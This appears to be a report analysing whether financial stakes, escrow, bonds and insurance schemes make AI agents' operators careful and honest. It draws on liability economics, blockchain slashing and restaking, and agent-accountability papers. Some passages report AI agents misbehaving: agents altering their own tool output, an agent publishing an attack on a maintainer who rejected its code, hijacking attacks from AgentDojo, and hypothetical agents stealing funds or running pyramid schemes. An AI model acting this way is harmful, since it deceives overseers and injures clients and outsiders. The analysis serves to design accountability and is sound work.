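The best evidence that limited liability changes conduct comes from American factories. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make those responsible for a toxic site pay for its cleanup, which costs $43 million on average. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three filed for bankruptcy and paid a fraction of the claim.

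When a subsidiary cannot pay, the agency may try to collect from its parent company. Until 1998, federal courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to, while courts in others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Ordinary oversight of a subsidiary no longer made a parent liable anywhere, but a parent that ran the polluting facility itself was still liable.

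Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, treat this ruling as a natural experiment because it gave new protection to parents with plants in the first group of regions and changed much less in the second. They use difference-in-differences to compare how emissions changed in the two groups between 1994 and 2003. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The comparison is unusually close because it sets each plant against others with the same parent and others that use the same chemicals.

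In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants released about 5 to 9 percent more toxic material into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. The increase in releases was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

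Akey and Appel find no clear change in output or employment, so their results support the prediction about care much more than the one about excessive activity, at least within existing plants. Akey and Appel suggest that cleanup and pollution-control costs are often fixed and so have little effect on how much a plant produces.

An effect of 5 to 9 percent is much smaller than the one in the worked example, where the accident risk rises tenfold as assets fall from 1,000 to 100. But the ruling only limited one way of making the parent pay, many subsidiaries could cover their own liabilities, and other environmental rules still applied. The plants report their own emissions, although the EPA audits the figures and can penalize false reports. The study is good evidence that managers respond to who will have to pay, but it can't be used to estimate how much less careful an AI agent's operator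 would be with a stake of a given size.

### How a stake differs from ordinary liability

Shavell's y is whatever a victim can collect, which is often much less than the injurer owns. Gilles argues that most Americans are judgment-proof because of the law rather than poverty. Legal exemptions protect much of their income, their homes, trusts and retirement funds, and bankruptcy can cancel what they still owe. He also cites the bankruptcy scholar Lynn LoPucki, who thought that most individuals and businesses either were already judgment-proof or could become so between the start of a lawsuit and the verdict. A claim below about $5,000 is usually not worth a lawyer's time, so even a rich defendant has little to fear from it.

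A stake avoids most of these problems. The operator locks it up before the work begins and cannot spend it, hide it or move it to a relative before the client makes a claim. If the contract's procedure for deciding claims is cheap, the client can also recover losses too small to justify going to court. For an anonymous operator whom nobody could sue, a $20,000 stake raises y from zero to $20,000, which lowers the accident risk in the worked example from 20 percent to 5 percent.

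When a client could sue the operator, the effect depends on what the contract says about the operator's other assets. Suppose a firm worth several million dollars runs the agent. Under ordinary strict liability, it would take full care, and the risk of an accident would be 1 percent. If the firm posts $20,000 in escrow and the client agrees to claim no more than that, the risk rises to 5 percent, even though the money in escrow may make the client feel safer.

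The stake doesn't weaken the firm's incentive to take care if the client can take it first and then sue for the rest, because the firm still faces the whole loss. The client also gets the first $20,000 without having to pursue the firm for it. So a client dealing with a solvent operator should check the remedies clause before the size of the stake.

### Are autonomous machines an extreme case?

Kovač (2020), in *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this theory to machines that make their own decisions. He expects them to learn from their own experience and behave in ways nobody could foresee, and he concludes that even strict liability may not lead to enough precaution. He thinks governments should regulate before accidents happen.

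The model describes someone who weighs the cost of care against a payment. In the running example, that is the agent's operator, who decides how much to spend on testing and supervision. An autonomous machine owns nothing, so if it were the party in the model, it would be the limiting case of a judgment-proof party and would take no care. The law article *Machines Without Principals* makes a similar point about the law: present machines are instruments of people and companies whom the law can hold responsible, though it expects fully autonomous ones to strain existing rules. Whether the client faces a judgment-proof party therefore depends, as before, on who the operator is.

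Kovač's later article, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021), is closer to this view. It attributes the problem to the existing legal persons who deal with AI, whose limited means could undermine both deterrence and compensation if a system develops in unintended ways.

Unforeseeable behavior is a separate difficulty from the judgment-proof problem. If the operator knows of no precaution that would make an accident less likely, spending more on care does not change p(x). Even an operator with unlimited assets would spend nothing on care, and a larger stake would not change that. Liability could still discourage the operator from running the agent at all, or give it a reason to study the risks first. Complete ignorance seems rare, however. An operator may not know which mistake its agent will make next but still know that limiting the size of transfers would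 reduce the losses from many possible mistakes.

Regulation in advance, minimum asset rules and compulsory insurance are reasonable responses to an operator with too few assets. Regulation helps because an inspector can insist on a precaution that a poor operator would otherwise skip. It is a weaker response to a machine whose behavior is unforeseeable. Shavell pointed out that safety regulation is only as good as the authority's ability to devise the right rules, and a regulator will find it hard to write rules against hazards that the machine's own developers cannot anticipate. He also noted that an injurer that complies still does not pay for the harm it causes, so it still has an incentive to engage in too much of the activity.

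Kovač's argument against a new legal status for AI systems is stronger. If an agent could be sued in its own name and owned only its $20,000 stake, it would be judgment-proof against any larger loss from the start. And if suits against the agent replaced suits against the operator, the operator would control the risk but be liable for little of it, much like the parent companies after *Bestfoods*.

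## Gains and harms outside the escrow contract

An agent that sells its client's customer list may earn a few thousand dollars and cost the client millions. The gain g and the harm h therefore set separate requirements for the stake:

S ≥ g/q to deter a deliberate breach, and

S ≥ h to repay the victims in full.

If only 60 percent of breaches lead to forfeiture, the victims of the other 40 percent get nothing from the stake, however large it is.

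### Four cases

Suppose an operator posts $20,000 and q is 60 percent, so that the stake deters breaches that gain it less than $12,000. Four different agents could back their promises with this stake:

| What the agent could do | Gain (g) | Stake that deters it (g/q) | Harm (h) | Effect of a $20,000 stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a commission for booking an overpriced hotel | $600 | $1,000 | $900 | Deters and repays |
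| Sell the client's customer list | $6,000 | $10,000 | $4.99 million | Deters, but repays 0.4% |
| Run the operator's own jobs on the client's idle computers | $40,000 | $66,667 | $8,000 | Repays, but does not deter |
| Empty a $100,000 trading account | $100,000 | $166,667 | $100,000 | Does neither |

Escrow suits the hotel booking well, because the sums are small and the client can find the loss by comparing prices.

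The estimate of harm from selling the customer list is the global average cost of a data breach in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the survey covered 602 organizations that had suffered an incident, and that the American average was $11.5 million. A small client would probably lose far less, but even a $200,000 loss would be ten times the stake. The average counts costs to the organization, such as lost business, investigation and legal fees, but excludes losses to the people on the list.

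The same stake does much less to prevent an accidental leak, because the operator chooses its precautions as though a leak would cost $12,000 instead of millions.

By using the client's idle computers, the operator saves $40,000 in rental costs, while the client pays $8,000 in extra charges. Both could have gained if the operator had offered to rent the computers. If the stake covers only the client's loss, the operator still profits from taking them without asking.

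The parties have to estimate both the gain g and the harm h when they set the stake. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1994) favored basing liability on harm rather than gain when courts make mistakes. If liability is based on gain, even a slight underestimate can fail to deter an act that does enormous damage, whereas liability based on harm will still deter the act after a similar error, provided that the harm is well above the gain.

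Suppose the contract's designer thinks the customer list would sell for $5,500, when it would really sell for $6,000, and requires a stake of about $9,170. The operator's expected loss from selling the list is $5,500, so it sells and comes out $500 ahead on average. A stake based on harm, with the same proportional error, would have been about $4.6 million, far more than enough to deter the sale.

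A court can order damages of that size after the event, but an operator has to lock up a stake beforehand. Locking up $4.6 million at 5 percent would cost it nearly $230,000 a year. It would be cheaper to base the stake on the estimated gain plus a wide margin. Tripling the stake to $27,500 would deter the sale unless the list was worth more than three times the estimate, though it still wouldn't repay the client. A stake based on the harm would be too small where the gain is larger, so $8,000 would not protect the idle computers.

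### Profits made elsewhere

Blockchain designers already rely on estimates of this kind. *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024) describes the usual test, which counts a protocol as safe if an attack would cost more than the attacker could expect to gain. In a common design, an attack requires at least a third of the total stake, and the attackers lose all the stake they used. If 900 validators each post 32 ether (Ethereum's currency), an attack costs at least 9,600 ether. Anyone can read the stakes from the ledger, but designers have to estimate the attacker's profit.

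Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, argue that this estimate can always turn out too low in a system that anyone may join anonymously. Their attacker joins the system and acquires whatever stake an attack requires. On a separate market, it sells the system's currency short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back more cheaply. The attacker then loses money inside the system by attacking, but the attack lowers the currency's price, and the profit from the short sale exceeds the loss. The attack doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as it fails less often than other traders expect.

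An agent's operator could also profit from a bet outside the escrow contract. Suppose an agent supplies price data to a small lending service, and its operator has staked $20,000 on the data being accurate. The operator uses another address to short $500,000 of the service's token, then has the agent publish a false price. If the token falls by 20 percent, the operator makes $100,000 and loses at most the $20,000 stake. Even if the smart contract detects the false price every time, so that q is 100 percent, the stake is too small because the gain depends on the size of a bet that the operator chose and nobody else knew about.

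Ford and Böhme describe their argument as a rough sketch. It assumes that enough traders will take the other side of the bet because they trust the system, which limits the profit in a small market. They also suggest that risk aversion and other costs explain why people rarely see such attacks on large systems. The argument doesn't necessarily apply to identified participants who can be sued for unlimited damages, so an attack is a much bigger worry with an anonymous operator than with a known firm.

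Most clients also have no token or shares that anyone could bet against. Bribes and the sale of information are more ordinary outside profits, and they can lower q as well as make g uncertain. If an agent takes a secret commission for choosing a supplier, the payment is the main evidence of the breach. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that such a payment may be hard to trace because blockchain addresses do not carry their owners' names and services called mixers can obscure where money came from. The paper also notes that investigators can sometimes identify an owner when he exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

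### Losses to people outside the contract

An agreement can do harm even if nobody breaks it. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose requiring an agent to prove mathematically, before each action, that the action respects the agreed terms. They acknowledge that an agreement may serve its parties while harming others, and that credible commitments can support harmful coordination.

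A stake can enforce a promise that harms people outside the contract. Two shops could each post $20,000 behind a promise that their pricing agents will not undercut each other. If the stake works, neither agent lowers its prices and customers pay more. A larger stake or a better way of detecting price cuts would harm the customers more.

More often, outsiders suffer from something the agent does for its client. A sales agent might, for instance, increase the client's revenue by misleading buyers. The client then has no reason to complain, and if only the client can make a claim, q is close to zero. Marino and Juels imagine an operator telling an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, which the agent does by launching a pyramid scheme. The victims may not know who runs the agent, or even that an agent is behind the scheme.

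A contract could also let outsiders make claims, but the parties would then struggle to estimate h because they wouldn't know how many people the agent might harm. If 10,000 buyers lost $50 each, a $20,000 stake would pay them $2 each, which is hardly worth claiming.

### Damage that appears too late

An operator normally gets its stake back when the job ends, but some damage takes longer to discover. Organizations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a SecureWorld article on IBM's findings.

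Suppose an agent works for a client for a year and could sell the customer list on any day. If the client always takes 183 days to notice, it can claim on the stake only for sales in the first half of the year. This lowers the probability of forfeiture from 60 percent to about 30 percent, so deterring a $6,000 sale takes a stake of $20,000 instead of $10,000. An operator that understands this will wait until the second half of the year, when the stake does not deter a sale.

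Keeping the stake in escrow for another 183 days would solve this problem. On a $20,000 stake, the operator would lose about $500 in interest. However, some breaches come to light much later than average, and no fixed period is long enough for every kind of damage. Marino and Juels point out that a fraudulent smart contract usually stays on the blockchain permanently, so it may go on attracting victims long after the agent that created it has stopped running.

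### Bonded Recourse

One response is to offer a stake only for damage that the parties can measure. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, sort an agent's actions into three classes. Reversible actions are ones software can reliably undo, such as saving a new version of a file. Compensable actions can cause damage, but only within known bounds, and the parties can measure it using agreed evidence. Deleting too many rows from a database is compensable if the operator can restore a backup and pay for whatever is still missing.

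The excluded class contains data theft, public leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude them even if the contract caps the payout, because a cap limits what the operator pays but not the damage. They want such actions to require explicit approval.

Before the agent takes a compensable action, the operator registers a contract that states what the agent may touch, how to repair damage, which losses count and how to calculate the payout. It also locks up a bond, which is the stake in this system. The agent may act only if

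bond ≥ open exposure + maximum payout for the new action.

The database contract has a maximum payout of $1,000 and a bond of $10,000. If ten earlier actions could still lead to payouts of $1,000 each, the agent cannot take an eleventh until one of them closes or the operator adds money. This rule ensures that the bond can cover every payout the operator has promised, but those payouts may not cover the harm. A deletion might cost the client $50,000 and still lead to a payout of only $1,000.

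When something goes wrong, the operator's software first tries to repair the damage. Signed records of the action and the repair then go into the payout formula, and anyone can challenge the resulting claim for a limited time. This quick procedure requires records that the database provider has signed or that anyone can check against public data. If only the operator's own software signed the records, an arbitrator decides the claim.

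Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system on a simulated database with deliberately introduced faults. They gave seven arrangements the same sequence of actions and measured harm in artificial units, each equal to one deleted row. Four of the arrangements show the main differences:

| Arrangement | Harm from actions that ran | Repaired | Paid from the bond | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
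| No safeguards | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission checks and local repair | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Bonded Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Over ten versions of the simulation, Bonded Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval: ±12.6 percentage points) compared with permission checks and local repair.

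The table is weaker evidence for posting a stake than it seems, because payouts account for less than half of the reduction. Uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units, of which 1,332 came from harmful actions that never ran under Bonded Recourse. The bond paid the other 1,198, about a third of the harm that remained after repairs. An ordinary escrow run by a single company with the same payout rule produced identical figures. The blockchain's advantage is that no single company can keep the money or block a claim, but the simulation did not test this.

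In a separate test, raising the bond from half the maximum payout to the full amount reduced uncompensated harm from 6,260 to 4,760 units. Raising it further made no difference because no payout could exceed that maximum.

Larger bonds do help when many actions fail at once. A bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but fell 2,983 units short of covering sixteen. AI agents could plausibly fail together like this, since a single faulty update could affect every client whose agent runs the same software.

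The quick procedure also relies on somebody challenging false claims. A challenger puts up a deposit, wins the claimant's deposit if the claim is false and loses its own if the claim is true. If the deposits are equal, each is b and checking a claim costs c, a challenge pays on average only when the probability that the claim is false exceeds

(1 + c/b)/2.

With deposits of $100 and a checking cost of $10, the challenger has to be more than 55 percent sure. With deposits of $10, the threshold rises to 100 percent, so nobody would challenge. In a simulation without challengers, losses rose about fivefold, from 3,782 to 18,853 units.

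These results come from artificial faults and an artificial measure of harm. Bindschaedler and colleagues also ran their software on a real database, a code repository and an imitation of a cloud service, but all on a machine the operator controlled. The records from those tests would therefore have gone to an arbitrator.

### Verifiable agent insurance

The scheme in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) avoids measuring harm. An agent's provider, which is the operator in this system, makes promises that a program can check, such as that the agent will email only people on a list. The provider attaches a fixed payout to each promise and deposits a reserve to fund the payouts. Despite its name, the scheme involves no insurer, and the reserve is the provider's stake.

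In the example, the payout is 0.1 ether and the reserve is 1 ether. Sending an email to the wrong person costs the provider 0.1 ether whether the email contains a lunch menu or the whole customer list. A provider tempted to break the promise to one client therefore weighs the gain against a single payout, not the whole reserve. A client who judges the deterrent by the size of the reserve may overestimate it.

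The system records the agent's actions in a log and regularly publishes a hash of it, so that nobody can alter earlier entries without detection. This matters because agents sometimes tamper with their own records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research found agents changing the output of their tools in about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed.

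A user who notices a broken promise files a claim and posts a deposit. The provider then has three days to send the log to a verifier, who compares it with the published hashes and checks whether the agent broke the rule. If the provider sends nothing or the log doesn't match, the user wins.

Hua and colleagues ran agents on three standard sets of tasks to find out how many violations such checks would catch. They also tried recording more information in a structured form, for instance by having the agent get the user's approval through a dedicated tool instead of in conversation.

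| Test | Runs with a violation | Detected | Detected with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attackers try to hijack the agent) | 427 | 93% | Not rerun |
| τ³-bench (airline and retail customer service) | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The checks also raised false alarms in 6.7 percent of the 298 runs without a violation, or 7.4 percent with structured records. In most of these false alarms, the user had authorized something in ordinary language, and the checks did not account for that authorization.

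The overall detection rate depends heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied 60 percent of the violations. AgentDojo's attacks often make the agent send money or information to a stranger, which is easy to check against a list. Customer-service agents break subtler rules, and without structured records the checks missed more than four fifths of the runs where this happened.

This greatly affects the payout that a promise needs. If every detected violation and every false alarm led to a payout, deterring a $6,000 gain would take a payout of about $10,500 at the overall rates, $8,300 with structured records, and $37,500 at the original customer-service rates. The true figures would be higher, because users also have to notice a violation and file a claim.

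The detection rates are approximate. Outside AgentDojo, a majority vote of three language models determined which runs contained violations. The vote matched the verdict of human reviewers in 27 of 30 sampled customer-service runs and 24 of 30 sampled office runs.

The design also assumes that the verifier is honest and independent of the provider. Hua and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the verifier, but these proofs would still depend on an accurate log. The system also assumes that the provider installs the recording software correctly at every point where the agent can act.

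The log can be misleading even when the software works. In a test on a live blockchain, Hua and colleagues deleted a forbidden action from the provider's records before publishing the hash. The user's claim failed, but it succeeded when the user had kept a signed receipt, which the software can send after each action.

If the reserve runs out, users can still file claims, but they have to wait in line. Suppose one faulty update causes 25 valid claims against the reserve of 1 ether. The first ten users receive 0.1 ether each. The other 15 get their deposits back and are owed the payout, which they receive only if somebody adds money to the reserve. The smart contract cannot force the provider to do so.

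A provider can also empty the reserve on purpose. If it knows a reliable way to make its agent break a promise, it can pose as a user, trigger violations and collect the payouts before the real victims file their claims. Hua and colleagues argue that it could do this only once, because everyone would see the empty reserve and the provider would lose its reputation. But that loss would not deter a provider that plans to commit one large theft and then disappear.

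Users have at most 30 days after a session ends to file a claim. A client that takes 183 days to discover a data leak will be too late unless the leak happened during a very long session. Only the user of a session can claim, so the people whose data leaked cannot.

### What remains without a stake

Bonded Recourse excludes the most serious risk in this report's running example. If an agent sends the client's $100,000 to an outside wallet, the transfer is irreversible, so the operator's bond would not cover the loss.

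That exclusion seems broader than necessary. The money may be impossible to recover, but the client's maximum loss is known to be $100,000. A stake of that size could repay the client in full, although deterring the theft would take a larger one. Since the required size is known, the difficulty here is the cost of the stake.

The harm from a data leak, h, is harder to estimate because the parties can't say in advance who will obtain the data or what they will do with it. Hua and colleagues can still attach a payout to sending data to an unauthorized address because their payout does not depend on the harm. If the operator would gain only $6,000 from selling a customer list, a moderate payout can deter the sale even though it would repay almost none of the damage.

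This works only for deliberate breaches whose gain somebody can estimate. Many of the worst harms aren't like that. An agent might publish medical records by mistake, or damage machinery and injure people who have never heard of its operator. The stake would have to reflect the size of the harm to make the operator careful enough, and nobody knows that size in advance. Any stake would help a little, but the parties couldn't tell whether it was enough.

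Hua and colleagues found one such case among the nine real incidents they examined. An agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him. The log could have recorded the publication, but their program cannot judge whether an article is defamatory. The maintainer also could not have filed a claim, because he was not the agent's user.

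Money may also be a poor remedy. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that compensation cannot undo every harm, so they want an agent to prove that an action is permitted before taking it. Bindschaedler and colleagues require approval for excluded actions for the same purpose. In their simulation, human approval reduced harm from executed actions by 42 percent, compared with 20 percent for Bonded Recourse, but it left victims of the remaining harm uncompensated. Approval also takes a person's time, which clients hope to save by using an agent.

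## What an agent really loses when its stake is forfeited

The effective stake is what the agent, or whoever decides for it, would lose if the escrow were forfeited. This can be much less than the amount in escrow. The calculations so far assume the two are equal, which is often wrong.

When 60 percent of breaches lead to forfeiture, for example, a $50,000 stake is just enough to deter a breach worth $30,000 to the operator. If the operator would bear only $10,000 of the loss, the same stake deters only breaches worth less than $6,000.

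### Who owns the stake

An AI agent usually owns nothing, so the loss falls on whoever put up the money. Under ERC-8004, for example, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, each agent's identity is a token that someone owns and can transfer, and payments to the agent go to the owner's address by default (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*).

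A stake works best when the operator posts its own money and controls how the agent behaves. Suppose instead that the operator runs the agent through a company with no other assets, and the company borrows $40,000 of the $50,000 stake. If the company forfeits the stake, it can't repay the loan, so the lender loses $40,000 and the operator loses $10,000. If the operator personally guaranteed the loan and could pay it, the operator would risk the full $50,000, but the client would see the same $50,000 on the ledger with or without the guarantee.

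Pooling has a similar effect. Ruan and Zhang suggested that smaller agents might pool their stakes. But if ten operators each contribute $5,000 to a common stake, a defector loses only $5,000 of its own money, while the other nine lose $45,000 between them. The operators have good reason to watch one another, though they may not be able to.

Sometimes the person who causes the breach has no money in the escrow. If an employee takes a bribe to misdirect the agent, the firm loses the stake, although the employee may lose his job. An outsider who hijacks the agent with hidden instructions loses nothing. In these cases, the stake only gives the firm a reason to guard against both.

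### Withdrawing the stake before anyone proves the breach

If the operator can withdraw its stake before anyone proves a breach, it loses only the cost of having locked up the money. At 5 percent a year, locking up $50,000 for a day costs less than $7.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, study this problem for attacks on a blockchain itself. Their attacker makes different participants accept conflicting versions of the ledger so it can spend the same money twice. Budish had earlier found that a short attack is surprisingly cheap, because the attacker pays only to hold enough computing power or stake for a while. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on what the attacker loses afterwards.

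The designers of a blockchain would like to confiscate the attacker's stake without harming honest participants. For this to work, there must be evidence that identifies at least some of the culprits. Honest participants must receive it before the attacker has cashed out, and they must then agree on a new version of the ledger without the attacker's stake, even though the attacker may try to disrupt the agreement. Budish and colleagues prove when a protocol can guarantee all this:

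| Honest participants | Message delays | Attacker's share of the resources | Can the protocol punish only the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May go offline | Within a known limit | One half or more | No |
| Always online | No known limit | One third or more | No, and the attacker may lose nothing |
| Always online | Within a known limit | Less than two thirds | Yes |
| Always online | Within a known limit | Two thirds or more | No |

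The final row applies to protocols that keep processing transactions whenever an attacker controls less than a third of the resources.

When participants may go offline, it is hard to tell the guilty from the innocent. Suppose two groups each own half of the resources, and one pretends never to have heard from the other. Both keep confirming transactions, as each should if the other were offline. The dishonest group later publishes its conflicting records, and a newcomer cannot tell which group cheated. Any rule that punished the dishonest group here would punish the honest one if the roles were reversed.

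Without a known limit on message delays, the attacker can give two honest groups conflicting information while messages between them are held up, then sell its stake before they discover the conflict. This is why Ethereum makes validators wait before they can withdraw. The known limit in Budish and colleagues' successful protocol may be days or weeks, long enough for people to contact each other outside the network if necessary.

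The thresholds of a half and two thirds concern attacks on the ledger, so they do not apply to the stake of an agent that robs its client. Timing is still a problem, because proof of the robbery, like proof of a data breach, may come after the waiting period has ended.

The thresholds matter if the people who decide on forfeiture are also the suspects. *The case against slashing?*, a 2024 post on the Cryptologie blog, asks whether attackers who control a third of a network could block the transactions that would punish them. An operator with enough votes in an oracle could protect its own stake in much the same way.

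### When the breach lowers the value of the stake

Some services require stakes in their own token, whose price may collapse when a breach becomes public. Suppose an operator stakes 50,000 tokens worth $1 each, and news of its breach cuts the price to 20 cents. If the client receives the tokens, they are worth only $10,000.

Although the forfeited tokens are worth only $10,000, defection costs the operator $50,000, because it would still own tokens worth that much if it had kept its promise. The fall in price reduces how much the stake can repay the client, but it does not by itself weaken the deterrent.

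Deterrence does suffer if the operator hedges. It could sell 50,000 borrowed tokens before the breach and buy them back at 20 cents afterwards, making $40,000. The forfeited tokens would then cost it only $10,000 overall. This hedge only offsets the fall in price, whereas Ford and Böhme's attacker bets enough to profit from the attack itself.

An operator also has less to lose if it expects the token's price to collapse whatever it does. Suppose 100 operators have each staked $50,000 in the same token, and any 34 of them can carry out an attack that would cut its price by 80 percent. An operator that expects 40 others to attack expects to lose $40,000 even if it stays honest. Joining the attack would cost it the remaining $10,000 if the protocol can confiscate its stake. Without confiscation, joining costs it nothing more, so a small bribe is enough to recruit it.

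Budish and colleagues report that Deb and others favor targeted slashing because a price collapse punishes everybody, which gives no single participant much reason to refuse a bribe. Their analysis assumes that slashing leaves the token's price largely intact after a successful attack. *The case against slashing?* disputes this because an attack would show that the network was not secure enough, so people would probably lose trust in the token anyway. If so, the effective stake in the example is nearer $10,000 than $50,000 for anyone who expects the attack to succeed.

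A token can also lose value for reasons unrelated to any breach. If its price falls by 60 percent halfway through a job, the $50,000 stake is worth only $20,000. Staking dollars, or a token that reliably tracks the dollar, avoids this risk and makes shorting the staked asset useless.

### One stake behind several promises

Suppose an operator has a stake of 100 behind promises to three clients. Breaking any one promise would gain it 60, but it would certainly forfeit the stake. Each client compares 100 with 60 and concludes that the operator will keep its word. But the operator can lose the stake only once. Breaking two promises gains it 120, and breaking all three gains it 180, which leaves it 80 better off after losing the stake.

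Catching the first breach quickly may not help the other clients. Once the stake is gone, nothing in escrow backs the remaining promises, so the operator might as well break them too. The other clients are safe only if they find out about the forfeiture and take back their money before the operator breaks its promises to them.

The stake would have to be 180 to remove the temptation. Three separate stakes of 60 would cost the same, so an operator that can break all its promises at once saves nothing by reusing a stake. Reuse saves money when each promise ends before the next begins.

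On blockchains, reuse of this kind is called restaking. Validators who have staked on one blockchain pledge the same stake to other services, such as data storage, and earn extra fees. Restaking protocols held more than $20 billion in January 2026, according to *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake* (Mamageishvili and Sudakov, 2026).

*Robust Restaking Networks* sets out when such a network is secure. Each service has a value to attackers and a minimum share of its pledged stake that an attack requires, such as a third. A group of validators can attack a set of services if it holds the required share in every one of them. The network is secure if, for every group and every set of services it could attack,

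total gain from the services ≤ total stake of the group.

The gains add up across services, but each validator's stake counts only once. The operator with three clients fails the test because its total gain of 180 exceeds its stake of 100.

Clients can't tell whether a service is safe by checking that service alone, even if it seems to have plenty of stake behind it. In an example from the paper, three validators each stake 1, each pair of them backs one service, and each of the three services is worth 1 to attackers. Attacking a service requires all the stake behind it. At first the network is just secure, because the three validators together would gain 3 and lose 3 by attacking every service. Then one of them loses its stake in an accident. The other two can now attack all three services, gaining 3 and losing 2. This includes the service that those two back together, even though the accident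 didn't affect its stake, which is still 2 against a gain of 1.

The remedy is a buffer, γ. The network must satisfy the stricter condition

(1 + γ) × total gain ≤ total stake

for every possible attack. The main theorem says that if a sudden shock then destroys a fraction ψ of all the stake, the total loss, including any attacks that follow, is less than

(1 + 1/γ)ψ.

Suppose the shock destroys stake worth D, and validators with stake B can then profit from an attack that gains them more than B. Before the shock, they and the owners of the lost stake could have made the same attack together, so the buffer guarantees that B + D is at least (1 + γ) times the gain. Since the gain is more than B, B + D is more than (1 + γ)B. Subtracting B shows that D is more than γB, so B is less than D/γ.

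With a buffer of 10 percent, a shock that destroys 0.1 percent of the stake can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1 percent. With a buffer of 50 percent, the limit is 0.3 percent. Without any buffer, a tiny shock can lead to the loss of all the stake. Suppose a service is worth $1 million to attackers, two validators back it with $1,000 and $999,000, and an attack needs all the stake. If a software error destroys the $1,000, the other validator can attack alone, forfeit its $999,000, and still come out $1,000 ahead.

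A 10 percent buffer would raise the stake of the operator with three clients from 180 to 198. But the theorem assumes the gains are known, and the buffer gives little protection if an agent's real temptation is twice the estimate.

Checking that a large network is secure is also hard, because the number of possible attacks grows very quickly with the network's size. EigenLayer, the project that introduced restaking, proposed a simple test that is sufficient but not necessary for security. Mamageishvili and Sudakov prove that any network that passes this test would be just as secure if it divided its existing stakes among the services and reused none of the stake, so reuse does not reduce the total stake such a network needs.

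Sharing stakes across services can save a good deal of money in other secure networks. In a small example, two validators stake 2 each. One backs a service worth 1 to attackers, and both back a service worth 3, which takes more than half its stake to attack. The shared stakes make this secure, but separate stakes would require 25 percent more money. In large networks, the saving can grow roughly with the square root of the number of validators. This works because no validator can attack every service alone. An agent that controls its clients' money directly can steal it without help, so sharing stakes is of little use to its operator.

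### Future income as part of the stake

An operator that steals may also lose future clients, which can make its effective stake larger than the sum in escrow. In the running example, the operator earns $1,000 a year. Suppose this is all profit, the operator expects it to continue indefinitely, and a dollar next year is worth 95 cents to it now. Its fees from next year onward are then worth $19,000 today. If a theft were sure to end them, the operator's effective stake would be $39,000, nearly double the $20,000 in escrow.

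The future income is worth much less as security if the operator can start again under another name. If a new identity could win the same business after two years, the operator would lose only about $1,850.

Gatta and colleagues build both possibilities into their model. An agent's reputation consists of a score and a measure of how much evidence supports it. A better or longer record brings in more business, so the volume of money that the agent handles, v, goes up. In each period the agent either works honestly or steals and starts again from a worse position. Its payoffs for the current period are

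honest work: fv − aκv − c

theft: (θ − κ)v − R.

Here f is the fee per dollar handled, κ is the stake as a share of the volume, a is the cost of locking up a dollar, and c is the cost of doing good work. The agent can steal a share θ of the volume, and R is the fixed cost of re-establishing itself after a theft. An agent that steals always loses its stake.

Leaving out the cost of good work, an agent at the highest possible volume, V, gains equally from theft and honesty when the stake is

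κ = (θ − f − R/V) / (1 − a).

Suppose an agent can steal half of what it handles, earns a 5 percent fee, pays 2 percent to lock up capital and would have to spend 10 percent of its peak volume to start again. The threshold stake is (0.50 − 0.05 − 0.10)/0.98, or about 36 percent of volume. At a peak volume of $100,000, that is about $35,700. A thief would take $50,000, lose the stake and spend $10,000 to start again, while an honest agent would earn $5,000 and pay about $700 for its capital. Each would be left with about $4,300.

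This comparison covers only one period. An agent needs a smaller stake if it has valuable future business, and a larger one if it spends a lot on doing good work.

The same agent needs no stake when it handles only $20,000. It could steal $10,000, but it would lose its fee and have to spend $10,000 to start again. A good record can therefore make an agent more dangerous, because clients trust it with sums large enough to be worth stealing.

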